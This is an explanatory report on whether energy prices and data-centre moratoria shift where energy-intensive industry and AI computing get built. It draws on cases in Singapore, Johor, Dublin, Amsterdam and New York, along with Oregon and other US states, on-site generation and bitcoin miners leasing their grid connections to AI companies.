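Aluminium is an extreme case. In *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location*, Saussay and Sato (2023) tested whether energy prices affect where manufacturers in general invest. They used data on 69,979 company takeovers across 41 countries and 22 manufacturing sectors between 1995 and 2014. About 22,000 of the takeovers were cross-border.

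They compared each sector's energy price in the buyer's country with that in the target company's country. Rich countries close to each other buy more of each other's companies for many reasons, so the model controls for lasting ties between each pair of countries. It also controls for anything that affects a whole country in a given year, such as a recession or a change in the exchange rate. The estimate therefore relies on differences between sectors. If gas gets cheaper in America, for example, chemical companies there should attract more foreign buyers than printing companies do.

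A 10% wider gap in energy prices went with 3.2% more acquisitions in the country with cheaper energy. The effect was about 4.5% in the most energy-intensive sectors and 2.7% in the least, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference between sectors was clearer in deals between rich countries, where energy prices had an effect of more than 3% in the most energy-intensive sectors and no detectable effect in the least. In a simulation, a carbon price of $50 a tonne in the European Union alone reduced cross-border purchases of EU companies by 4.8% on average, but by 0.8% in Sweden and 16.1% in Bulgaria.

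The study counts takeovers rather than factories. A company that buys a foreign plant may not move its production, so the estimates are weak evidence of how much capacity moves.

In *Do local energy prices and regulation affect the geographic concentration of employment?*, Kahn and Mansur (2013) compared manufacturing employment in neighbouring American counties, which share much of the same climate, workforce and access to markets. They found that energy-intensive industries cluster where electricity is cheap. Using American data, Joseph Aldy and William Pizer estimated that a $15 carbon price would raise net imports by no more than 0.8%, even in the most energy-intensive industries.

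The averages are small mainly because most manufacturers spend little on energy. If electricity is 2% of a factory's costs, a 10% price increase raises those costs by 0.2%, which is rarely worth moving for. For the smelter in the example above, the same increase raises costs by 3.1%, which is often more than its profit margin in a bad year.

Companies can also adapt without moving. Fontagné, Martin and Orefice, in *The Many Channels of Firms Adjustment to Energy Shocks*, studied French manufacturers from 1996 to 2019. When a firm's energy price rose, it used less energy, imported more of its components and raised its export prices, but its output and employment still fell. Swedish manufacturers responded less in data for 2004 to 2022, barely reducing their electricity use even over five years, and their employment mostly didn't change significantly, according to CERE's *New paper on the effects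 of energy price shocks*. A smelter has fewer ways to adapt, because the chemistry requires a minimum amount of power and the metal sells at a world market price.

Saussay and Sato's most energy-intensive group includes every sector that spends more than about 4% on energy, so it combines smelting with industries that use far less power. The group's average response of 4.5% therefore probably understates how strongly smelters react to energy prices. An AI data centre, which spends 7% on energy, would belong to the same group.

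## Freezes on new data centres, from Singapore to New York

A connection freeze stops new data centres but leaves existing ones running. It therefore affects developers who can still build elsewhere, unlike an aluminium company, which can't easily move its smelter. Singapore and Amsterdam both imposed a freeze in 2019, and Dublin followed in 2021. In July 2026 New York became the first American state to impose one.

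### Why a freeze takes years to show

A freeze stops applications that are still pending, but projects already approved usually go ahead because their developers have spent money relying on that approval and could sue.

Suppose a region with 1,000 MW of data centres approves another 200 MW each year, and every site opens three years after approval. The region then freezes approvals for two years.

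| End of year | Capacity without a freeze | Capacity with a freeze in years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 MW | 1,200 MW |
| 2 | 1,400 MW | 1,400 MW |
| 3 | 1,600 MW | 1,600 MW |
| 4 | 1,800 MW | 1,600 MW |
| 5 | 2,000 MW | 1,600 MW |
| 6 | 2,200 MW | 1,800 MW |

Capacity grows by 40% during the freeze. Growth stops only in years 4 and 5, long after approvals resume, so a freeze does not help a grid operator who is short of power this winter.

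The relocation lag also has a different starting point. China's mining ban shut down running machines, so the lag began at the shutdown. A freeze blocks new sites, so the lag is best measured from the date the refused site would have opened to the date an equivalent one opens elsewhere. A developer who spends an extra year finding new land and then builds at the same speed opens a year late. If the new location approves projects faster, the developer may lose no time.

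### Singapore's pause

Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its fuel. Data centres used about 7% of its electricity in 2020. The government told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing the growth of data centres, and its Economic Development Board later cited land, water, energy and the country's climate commitments as the reasons. The state owns most industrial land, so it could enforce the pause largely by declining to release sites.

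Developers still built data centres that already had permission during the pause, according to DCD's *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. In July 2022 Singapore's government began a pilot scheme in which companies could bid to build new ones. Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* reported that it received more than 20 bids. A year later the government provisionally awarded about 80 MW, split among four operators, according to EDB (2023). The pause formally lasted three years, but developers waited about four for any new capacity.

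A second round released 200 MW. The winning projects had to get at least half their power from green sources and meet high efficiency standards, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Singapore's government now chooses which data centres get built, and the two rounds together released less power than a single large AI campus now uses.

### Johor's growth, in megawatts

The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. It has much more land, cheaper power and a short connection to Singapore's undersea cables. Its first data centre opened in 2020, and it had only 10 MW at the start of 2021, according to Mah's *Johor*. The table shows capacity in operation, but the figures come from different property consultants and aren't a consistent series.

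| Date | Johor's capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 MW | Industry count |
| 2024 | 397 MW | Industry count |
| 2025 | 500 MW | Forecast made in August 2025 |
| End of 2025 | 680 to 790 MW | Johor's 2024 share of Malaysian capacity, applied to the 2025 total |

The 2024 figure and the Malaysian totals come from *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies. The 500 MW forecast comes from JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025).

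Some published figures are much larger. The Star's *Johor anchoring regional data centre boom* (2025) gave a total of 5.8 GW for mid-2025, but this included 2 GW of newly announced projects and evidently much other unbuilt capacity, since all of Malaysia had about 1 GW running at the end of that year.

AMRO says Singapore's ban helped boost investment in Johor, and Mah also dates the boom from it. But the ban can't be the whole explanation, because Johor grew fastest after Singapore had eased it. By then companies everywhere were looking for AI sites. Malaysia offered them tax incentives, and both American and Chinese firms regarded it as neutral ground. In 2023 it also introduced a fast track for power approvals, which cut the time needed for a new data centre from three or four years to as little as 12 months. AMRO points out that Singapore's new conditions suit some smaller operators but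 not hyperscalers, so the easing did little to bring the biggest projects back.

### How long the move to Johor took

In about five years, Singapore had approved 14 data centres on state industrial land, with a combined capacity of 768 MW. At that rate, a three-year pause blocked approval of roughly 460 MW. If each site had taken two years to build, that capacity would have opened between 2021 and 2024.

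Johor had 397 MW in 2024 and, by every estimate above, passed 460 MW in 2025. It had replaced the capacity Singapore refused, by this rough calculation, about a year after Singapore would have finished building it. The lag was longer at the start. GDS, a large Chinese operator, broke ground in Johor only in April 2022, nearly three years into the pause, and some demand went to the Indonesian island of Batam instead.

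In the calculation, all of Johor's capacity results from Singapore's refusals. This overstates their effect, because Johor would have attracted some data centres anyway. But Johor has done much more than replace the data centres Singapore refused, and the region may now have more computing power than if Singapore had stayed open and Malaysian officials had never noticed the opportunity.

Later arrivals moved much faster than GDS. Princeton Digital Group finished the first phase of a 150 MW campus 14 months after buying the land. Epoch AI has tracked another campus, run by GDS's former international business, DayOne, where workers began clearing land in June 2023. Its computing equipment could draw 50 MW by the end of 2024 at the latest, 240 MW by January 2026 and 473 MW after that. The campus can use more power than Singapore has released in its two rounds combined. Once a neighbour has land,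 power lines and helpful officials ready, a developer turned away elsewhere can have a data centre running there in little more than a year.

### Johor's own limits

Johor has since begun to turn projects down. AMRO reports that the state rejected about 30% of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators hadn't shown they would use resources sustainably. By the end of that year, data centres had applied for more than 11,000 MW of power, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity.

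Water has caused more trouble than electricity. The Star's *Malaysia's data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Johor said it would stop approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres, which an official said could use up to 50 million litres of water a day. The tiers rate how well a building copes with equipment failures and aren't directly related to water use. AI and cloud companies mostly build to higher tiers, so the rule probably didn't affect them. The 50 million litre figure also looks far too high for a basic site, since at AMRO's rate of 4.2 million litres a day per 100 MW, that much water would cool about 1,200 MW.

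Johor then asked operators to suspend the expansion of water-based cooling until mid-2027, as AsiaNews reported in *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027*. In July 2026 people protested against a data centre complex in the south of the state, the first such protests in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

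In November 2026 Johor had 19 operating data centres, which together were allowed to use 21.3 million litres of water a day, or 1.05% of the state's treated water (Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026)). Developers had asked for 73 million litres a day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). At AMRO's rate of water use, the approved amount would cool about 500 MW of data centre capacity and the requested amount about 1,700 MW.

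Johor almost certainly has more than 500 MW running, so some operators must already be using less water than AMRO assumes. They can recycle it or cool with air, which usually takes more electricity. The limit affects how companies cool their chips much more than how many they install. Another 1,500 MW is under construction in the state, according to TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*.

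### Dublin's connection rules

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large data centres around Dublin. By 2021 the grid operator, EirGrid, was warning that Ireland might run short of power in winter. That November the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told EirGrid and the company that runs the local wires to judge each new data centre by whether its part of the grid had room, whether it could bring generators or batteries to match its demand, and whether it could cut its power use on request.

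The regulator considered an outright moratorium but chose these tests instead. Around Dublin, they had nearly the same effect as a moratorium because the local grid had no spare capacity. EirGrid said it didn't expect to connect any more data centres there until 2028.

Companies that already had connection contracts kept them, and those contracts covered far more power than they were using. Irish data centres' electricity use kept rising despite the freeze, from about 4 TWh in 2021 to 7 TWh in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Annual growth slowed from roughly 30% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This slowdown began a year or two after the new rules and then deepened, as the example at the start of this section would suggest, though weaker demand for ordinary cloud services may have contributed.

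The relocation lag is harder to estimate for Dublin than for Singapore because no single place took the projects Dublin refused. If growth in 2024 had stayed at 20%, Irish data centres would have used about 630 gigawatt-hours more that year, an average of 72 MW. Worldwide, data centres' annual consumption grew by that much about every three days in 2025. The companies already had sites across Europe where they could add a hall, so the lag may have been a few months for work that could run anywhere, but customers who needed computers in Ireland had no replacement for the refused capacity.

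In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that allows connections again, under strict conditions. A large new data centre must have generators or batteries, on or near its site, that can supply as much power as it may draw from the grid. These must take part in the wholesale market so they can help other users when power is short. Within six years, the owner must also match at least 80% of the site's yearly consumption with new renewable generation in Ireland.

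An AI company could afford the backup plant. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne campus in Johor cost about $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment. At an assumed $2 million per megawatt, backup plant would add about 5%. The policy replaces a refusal with something closer to a surcharge, and probably means more gas turbines around Dublin.

### Amsterdam's one-year pause

In July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres. Officials wanted the land for housing and other businesses, and the local grid was running short of capacity. About a year later the two municipalities lifted the pause and introduced rules on where data centres could go and how efficient they had to be. Amsterdam allowed for roughly 670 MW of growth by 2030.

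The pause was shorter than the time it takes to plan and build a large data centre, and projects that already had permission continued. A developer who waited lost at most a year, and may have lost almost nothing if they spent it on designs and a grid application. Developers therefore had little reason to relocate.

The Dutch government went further in 2022 and stopped new data centres of more than 10 hectares and 70 MW nationwide. It exempted two northern municipalities where Google and Microsoft had already built very large ones. The exemption made sense because those areas had space and strong power lines, but it also allowed the companies with the most reason to object to keep growing.

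### New York's order and the stricter bill

The American freezes of 2026 mostly work through permits rather than the grid, because governors and councils have more control over permits. The main measures stood as follows in early December.

| Measure | What it covers | How long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's bill, LD 307 | New data centres of 20 MW or more | Until 1 November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
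| New York's executive order | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Until the state finishes a review, expected to take about a year | In force since 14 July |
| New York's bill | State environmental permits for new sites of 20 MW or more | One year | Passed in June, awaiting the governor |
| Oregon's land order | State land and property | Until 1 July 2027 | In force since September |
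| Oregon's permit order | Air and water pollution permits | Until July 2027 | In force since October |
| Virginia's proposal | New data centres statewide | Three years | A senator's proposal |
| Federal bill | New AI data centres above 20 MW | Until Congress passes several other laws | Not passed |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her order on 14 July. It requires the state's environment department to hold certain permit applications until another department has studied how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Data centres had requested nearly 12 GW of grid connections by May 2026, more than 8 GW of it in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

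Lawyers disagree about how firm the one-year limit is. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says that the order has no fixed deadline. Anderson Kill, another law firm, says the study is due within 12 months, but agrees that the pause ends with the findings rather than on a set date. If the study is late, the freeze presumably continues.

Many projects fall outside the order. Applications that the department declared complete before 14 July can go ahead, as can projects that need only local permits. The order also exempts sites used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing, including the state's own AI research consortium. Developers can also build a 49 MW site, though a later law might cover it.

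The order can still stop large projects. Developers plan a $19.4 billion data centre in Genesee County, in the west of the state. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that Hochul's staff, when asked about that site, expected the order to affect any project that still needed a permit from the department.

The legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June. It lowers the threshold to 20 MW and adds public hearings and separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. It would also impose requirements on existing ones, according to Facilities Dive. But it exempts any project that has started construction, which the governor's order does not. The bill had still not reached the governor on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

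The choice between the two thresholds matters less than the argument over it suggests, because the large data centres waiting to connect are, on average, far above either limit. The bill's sponsor counted 28 of them in the state's grid queue, with a total demand of 9,682 MW (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*), or an average of 346 MW each.

It is uncertain how much construction New York's freeze will hold back. The state hadn't been a destination for the biggest data centres, as ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) noted. Ohio's experience with large-load tariffs also suggests that many queued requests for grid connections are speculative. Serious projects will be delayed by about a year if the review finishes on time.

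### Maine's veto

Maine nearly froze new data centres before New York did. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill to stop approvals for sites of 20 MW or more until November 2027, while a council studied the industry (LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and supporters lacked the votes to override her.

Mills objected to the freeze because of one project, a data centre that developers wanted to build in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. She vetoed the bill after lawmakers refused to exempt that site, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council.

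### Oregon's permit pause

Oregon has been one of the ten largest American markets for data centres because it has cheap electricity, a mild climate, generous property tax breaks and no sales tax. Its governor, Tina Kotek, moved towards a freeze in steps over the second half of 2026.

On 30 July Oregon Governor Kotek cancelled the sale of 32 acres of state land in Salem, the state capital, where a California developer planned a $5 billion data centre. It wasn't clear that this would stop the project, according to *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (Dake, 2026). In August she backed local moratoria and said the state had no authority to impose its own, according to the Oregon Governor's Office.

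In September Kotek told every state agency to pause work on requests for state land until July 2027 (Oregon Governor's Office, *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*), though information from her office showed that no agency was considering such a request. Local officials in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has most of its data centres in the state, doubted that her campaign would slow their growth (Sierra, 2026, *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*).

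A stronger order followed on 9 October. In a letter, Kotek told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July 2027. She also stopped work on changing city and county wastewater permits to accommodate such centres. Most of the largest data centres can't be built in Oregon without these permits, even on private land, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called the result a de facto moratorium.

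Governor Kotek said in August that she couldn't impose a statewide moratorium, but by October she had in effect imposed most of one, without restricting the electricity supply. The pause could delay a very large Amazon site at Boardman that is waiting for an air permit, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). Kotek wants time to consider new rules before the state legislature meets in January. The order's effect will depend largely on those rules, since nine months is a short interruption for a company that has been building in the state for 15 years.

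### Virginia and the other states

Within a week of Oregon's order, a Virginia senator had proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, according to a DCD headline of 15 October. A freeze in Virginia, the industry's largest hub, would affect far more planned computing than New York's. But the proposal is far from becoming law. Legislators from counties that rely on data centre taxes have strong reasons to oppose it, and approved projects would keep opening for years if the final law exempted them.

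Fifteen state legislatures considered moratorium bills in their 2025–26 sessions, according to a count quoted by the North Dakota Legislature. In December, only New York's bill was still close to becoming law.

### Local moratoria

Cities and counties have acted much more readily than states. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that the United States had more than 100 local moratoria in 2026, and that most states had at least one by August. Most of these moratoria are pauses while officials write rules on noise, water or distance from homes.

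Almost 40 local governments in Georgia have approved a moratorium on new data centres, according to a Georgia Tech count reported in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Even if each moratorium covered a whole county, about three-quarters of Georgia's 159 counties would still accept applications.

Local pauses also tend to be short. Hillsboro, the centre of the industry around Portland, adopted Oregon's first pause, which lasts 120 days. Charlotte, North Carolina, chose 150 days and exempted existing projects, though a county in Maryland chose two years. A developer that needs a year or more to secure chips and a grid connection can often wait out a 120-day pause without delaying its opening.

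Together, these freezes may have a larger effect than their individual lengths suggest. Aton describes a growing patchwork of local rules that adds time and cost, and companies find it harder to lobby hundreds of councils than one legislature. A pause also gives opponents time to organise, and some pauses will end in permanent restrictions.

### The federal bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres with a peak load above 20 MW. Neither chamber of Congress had passed it by early December.

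The bill sets no end date for the moratorium, which would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from dangerous AI products, including a government review before companies release them. Congress would also have to pass laws to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share its economic gains more widely, and prevent data centres from raising household bills or harming the environment. If Congress failed to meet just one of these requirements, the moratorium would stay in place, so its opponents have reason to regard it as a ban.

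To limit leakage, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would also bar exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards. The state and local freezes have no equivalent, because states don't control foreign trade and can't stop a developer from moving to another state.

### What the freezes are meant to protect

Household bills are the main concern in New York. Foley & Lardner quote the order's reasoning that everyday New Yorkers shouldn't pay for grid upgrades that large users need. Hochul was also running for re-election, and candidates in several states had blamed their defeats on their support for data centres. Water is a bigger concern in Johor and one of several complaints in Oregon. Singapore and Amsterdam were short of land.

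Jobs are usually an argument against a freeze, as in Maine. Amazon said Oregon's pause would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. Construction employs many people temporarily, but AMRO says a typical data centre has only 30 to 50 permanent staff.

The risks of AI itself hardly feature outside the federal bill. New York's review covers energy, water, air quality, noise and the effect on disadvantaged communities, but not what the computers are used for. Hochul has promoted the use of AI in state government, as Data Center Watch points out, and her order specifically protects the state's AI research centre.

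These motives affect how a freeze ends. A developer can offer to pay for the power lines if officials are worried about bills, or install a different cooling system if they are worried about water. New York has suggested that developers contribute $1 million to the host community for each megawatt of demand, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*. That is less than 3% of what the DayOne campus cost per megawatt, and an AI company would gladly pay it to start a year earlier. Someone who wants a freeze because AI is developing too fast would see no benefit from such a deal, and might find that the other supporters no longer wanted the freeze.

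### Where refused projects have gone

Greenberg Traurig warns that New York's order could drive investment elsewhere. It is too early to tell, since a developer who left the state in July would still be arranging land and power in December. The better-documented American cases involve local refusals, after which the developers moved only a short distance.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre known as Project Blue, which would have used the city's water system. The vote kept the project off that system, but the developer stayed with the same site, which lay outside the city limits in Pima County. It switched to a cooling design that needed much less water and arranged to buy electricity from the local utility. State regulators approved the power agreement in December.

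Microsoft dropped a planned site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. In January 2026 the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant, where the company was already building its Fairwater campus, approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centres. Microsoft might have asked for those buildings anyway, so they aren't necessarily replacements for the Caledonia site. Still, Caledonia residents who opposed the project because of its demand on the regional grid gained very little.

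Some refusals are reversed before the developer looks elsewhere. In September 2025, Saline Township in Michigan turned down a rezoning request for a data centre of more than 1 GW, intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, and the township, which has only a few thousand residents, settled within weeks and let the project proceed.

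## Whether energy policy can steer where AI is built

AI companies are far more reluctant than bitcoin miners to leave a site, because the parts that can't be moved take a year or more to replace. Many miners shipped their machines abroad when China banned bitcoin mining. After Tucson refused Project Blue, a proposed data centre, the developer kept the same land and changed the cooling system.

### What has to move

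A modern bitcoin machine draws about 3.6 kW and needs only a socket, a fan and a low-bandwidth internet connection. An AI site needs a purpose-built hall with liquid cooling, a substation, high-capacity fibre links and often its own generators.

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computers per MW | About $1.1 million, assuming $4,000 per S21 XP | About $30 million |
| Cost of everything else per MW | A shed, fans and transformers | About $14 million |
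| Income lost per MW in a two-month closure | About $86,000 at December 2026 prices | About $1.4 million |
| Time to move into an existing building | Up to 55 days, as in 2021 | About 150 days |
| Time to build a new gigawatt site | Not comparable, since mines are smaller | Just over one year to 3.6 years |

The AI costs come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the construction times come from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The income figure for AI assumes the site only breaks even.

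About two-thirds of an AI site's cost is therefore equipment that its owner could in principle move by lorry. But the owner would need an empty hall with the right cooling and a large grid connection, and few exist. Epoch AI allows 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network, even when the shell is already finished. That is nearly as long as the 177 days the entire bitcoin network took to recover from China's ban.

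Very large campuses take longer still. Meta plans 5 GW for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company expects to complete the first 2 GW by 2030.

Before construction starts, though, a developer has little to lose by going elsewhere, so energy policy steers AI mostly by influencing where new data centres are built. This can still quickly shift where AI capacity is located. If data-centre power requirements double each year, as Ostrovsky estimates, half of the capacity running at the end of a year will have opened during that year.

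### How far AI can be from its users

Chatbot users barely notice the delay caused by distance to a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds to the response time. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may need faster responses, so some computing will have to stay close to its users.

Training is harder to spread out. The chips working on a large model have to combine their results every few seconds, and companies prefer to put them on one campus. A single training run could therefore depend on whether one grid operator is willing to supply several gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tested whether a company could avoid this by dividing a 10 GW run among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare.

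The method, called data parallelism, works like this:

1. Every site holds a copy of the model.
2. The company divides a large batch of training data among the sites in proportion to their computing power.
3. Each site calculates how its share of the data should change the model.
4. The sites pass these changes around a ring of fibre-optic cable and combine them.
5. Every site makes the same combined change to its copy, and the next step begins.

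Epoch AI considered a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A 100-day run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The sites would have to exchange their results in under a quarter of a second at each step to keep the slowdown to no more than 5%.

The distance adds little delay. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. At 16 bits each, 72 trillion parameters come to 1,152 trillion bits, which a link carrying 6,000 trillion bits per second would send in 0.19 seconds. The total is about 0.22 seconds.

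Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres would cost $90 billion before any servers, so the network would add less than 1% to that cost.

By the same arithmetic, if the sites were on opposite sides of the Atlantic and had to share one cable like MAREA, each exchange would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the calculation itself, and the run could take more than twice as long. A company could reduce the delay by using a smaller model, exchanging results less often or laying more cables. But on this evidence, splitting a run between Illinois and Georgia is much easier than splitting it between America and Europe.

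Epoch AI chose a demanding case, since much of the computing in modern training goes into having models generate practice data or attempt problems, which companies can spread across sites more easily. Some have also tried splitting the harder part. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and the chipmaker Nvidia tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Splitting a training run across sites adds links that can fail, and the company has to get permits in many places, including for the fibre between the sites. Epoch AI expects companies to keep choosing large single campuses where they can, and to split their clusters mainly when they need more than 10 GW. A county that refuses a giant campus can keep it out, but probably can't stop the training run.

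### What holds AI in place apart from power

Most of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, but China would host far more of it if location depended only on available electricity. According to Epoch AI, 30 GW would take about 2.5% of China's power generation and 5% of America's. China also has cheap electricity in its western computing hubs, but American export controls keep the best chips out.

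Those export controls also limit where a company could go if it had to leave the United States. It can move its chips from Virginia to Texas without an export licence, but it may need one to send them to a country with spare hydropower.

A government may require hospitals, banks or public bodies to keep certain records in the country, and some governments want domestic computing for its own sake. Such data laws can keep the computers that handle those records in the country, but they give a company little reason to train a general-purpose model there.

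A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it. Every site that answers users needs its own copy of the weights, so a company with a very valuable model has reason to be careful about where it serves customers as well as where it trains. In 2024 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued that American intelligence agencies could protect models better at home than abroad.

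AI companies' finances also limit where they can build. Utilities worry that a young AI company might go bankrupt and leave them with unused power lines. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build data centres for them. Those partners bring their own sites and utility contracts, which narrows the choice of location.

The need for staff restricts a data centre's location less once it is running, since a typical one permanently employs only a few dozen people. Construction can require far more. About 3,000 workers were at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, and a remote county with plenty of power may struggle to find enough electricians and pipefitters for a project of that size.

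The Gulf states attracted AI companies with cheap energy, government investment and light regulation, but data centres there are also at risk of attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened technology sites in a video that showed Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion project in the Emirates.

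A discount on electricity can't do much to offset the risk of building in a war zone. A 1 GW site costs around $44 billion to build, and even free electricity would save it only about $590 million a year. If being in a war zone added an annual 2% chance of losing the site, to pick an illustrative figure, the expected loss would be $880 million a year.

### Generating power on site

A developer who can't get a grid connection may be able to stay in the same country, or even the same county, by generating power at the data centre. The main advantage is speed. American requests for connections of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI, while xAI opened its first 140 MW in 122 days with gas turbines.

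The extra cost of generating power on site is tolerable. Suppose turbines cost $2 million per megawatt, and a site with 1 GW of computing equipment needs 1,370 MW of them to cover cooling, other overheads and some spare capacity. The turbines would cost about $2.7 billion, or 6% of what the site costs to build. Leaving the finished site idle for four months would waste about as much. Turbines at twice that price would add only 12%, though the fuel might also cost more than grid power.

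Fuel and permits are harder to arrange than money. A gigawatt of gas generation may need a large new pipeline. In the United States, sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements. Epoch AI says a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that threshold in a few hours, so companies use diesel mostly for backup. Gas is cleaner, but a large gas plant still needs permits. Epoch AI says xAI may have installed many of its turbines before it had them.

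When a developer generates power on site, control passes from the utility to the officials who issue air permits, so the developer can't avoid the 2026 orders in New York and Oregon by buying turbines.

Many developers treat on-site power as temporary. The Abilene site was due to start on gas and then connect to the grid, where it could use more of Texas's wind power. A utility that can't supply a site now may still influence where developers build if it promises a connection in three years.

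In 2024, the Institute for Progress recommended on-site power as a way to keep AI in America. It expected AI to need more than 130 GW of additional power worldwide by 2030, while American generation was forecast to grow by only 30 GW. It said most new AI capacity would have to go abroad if nothing changed, and pointed to a 5 GW campus proposed in Brazil and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati AI company. That forecast could still come true, but so far American developers have mostly found other ways to get power at home.

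### Bitcoin miners as landlords

One of those ways is to take over a bitcoin miner's grid connection. The table shows four recent leases by the mining companies Riot Platforms and Hut 8.

| Lease | Capacity | Length | Value | Value per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8, River Bend, December 2025 | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.9 million |
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas, 2026 | 191 MW | 20 years | $9.1 billion | $2.4 million |
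| Riot, Corsicana, Texas, November 2026 | 910 MW | 15 years | About $28 billion | $2.1 million |
| Hut 8, undisclosed site, December 2026 | 200 MW | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $2.0 million |

The rents are surprisingly close, though the figures aren't strictly comparable. Riot counts only the power available to computers, while the 200 MW in Hut 8's latest lease is the capacity of the whole grid connection, and the landlords pay for different amounts of construction.

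Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* gives the terms of the Rockdale lease, and The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $9.1bn, 20-year cloud deal with bitcoin miner Riot Platforms* identifies the tenant as Anthropic. Riot hasn't named its Corsicana tenant, but 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026) reports that it is the same AI lab, which would make it Anthropic.

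Corsicana shows why miners are changing businesses. The tenant will pay an average of about $1.8 billion a year, even if it doesn't use all the capacity, and will cover nearly all the running costs, including electricity. The annual payment equals about 23 cents for each kilowatt-hour the computers could use. In early December, an efficient mining machine running on five-cent power earned less than one cent per kilowatt-hour after electricity costs.

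Riot still has to spend about $2 million per megawatt on construction, or $1.8 billion in all. It sold 20,264 bitcoins in the first nine months of 2026, mainly to pay for data centres. Its mining revenue fell from $161 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $116 million a year later, although it mined 16% more coins.

The tenant gains time. Riot plans to hand over the first 400 MW in September 2027, ten months after announcing the lease, and the last 310 MW in July 2028. Hut 8 (2026) announced its latest lease on 1 December, and EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports that the company aims to finish in the second quarter of 2027, using a connection that is already live. These are company targets, and large building projects often run late, but even a year's delay would leave both projects far ahead of a developer who joined a 55-month queue.

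Other miners have made similar deals. TeraWulf has announced more than $12 billion in long-term contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and its income from leasing passed its income from mining in the first quarter of 2026, according to CoinShares, an investment firm that runs a fund of mining companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported in April that the big mining companies were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year.

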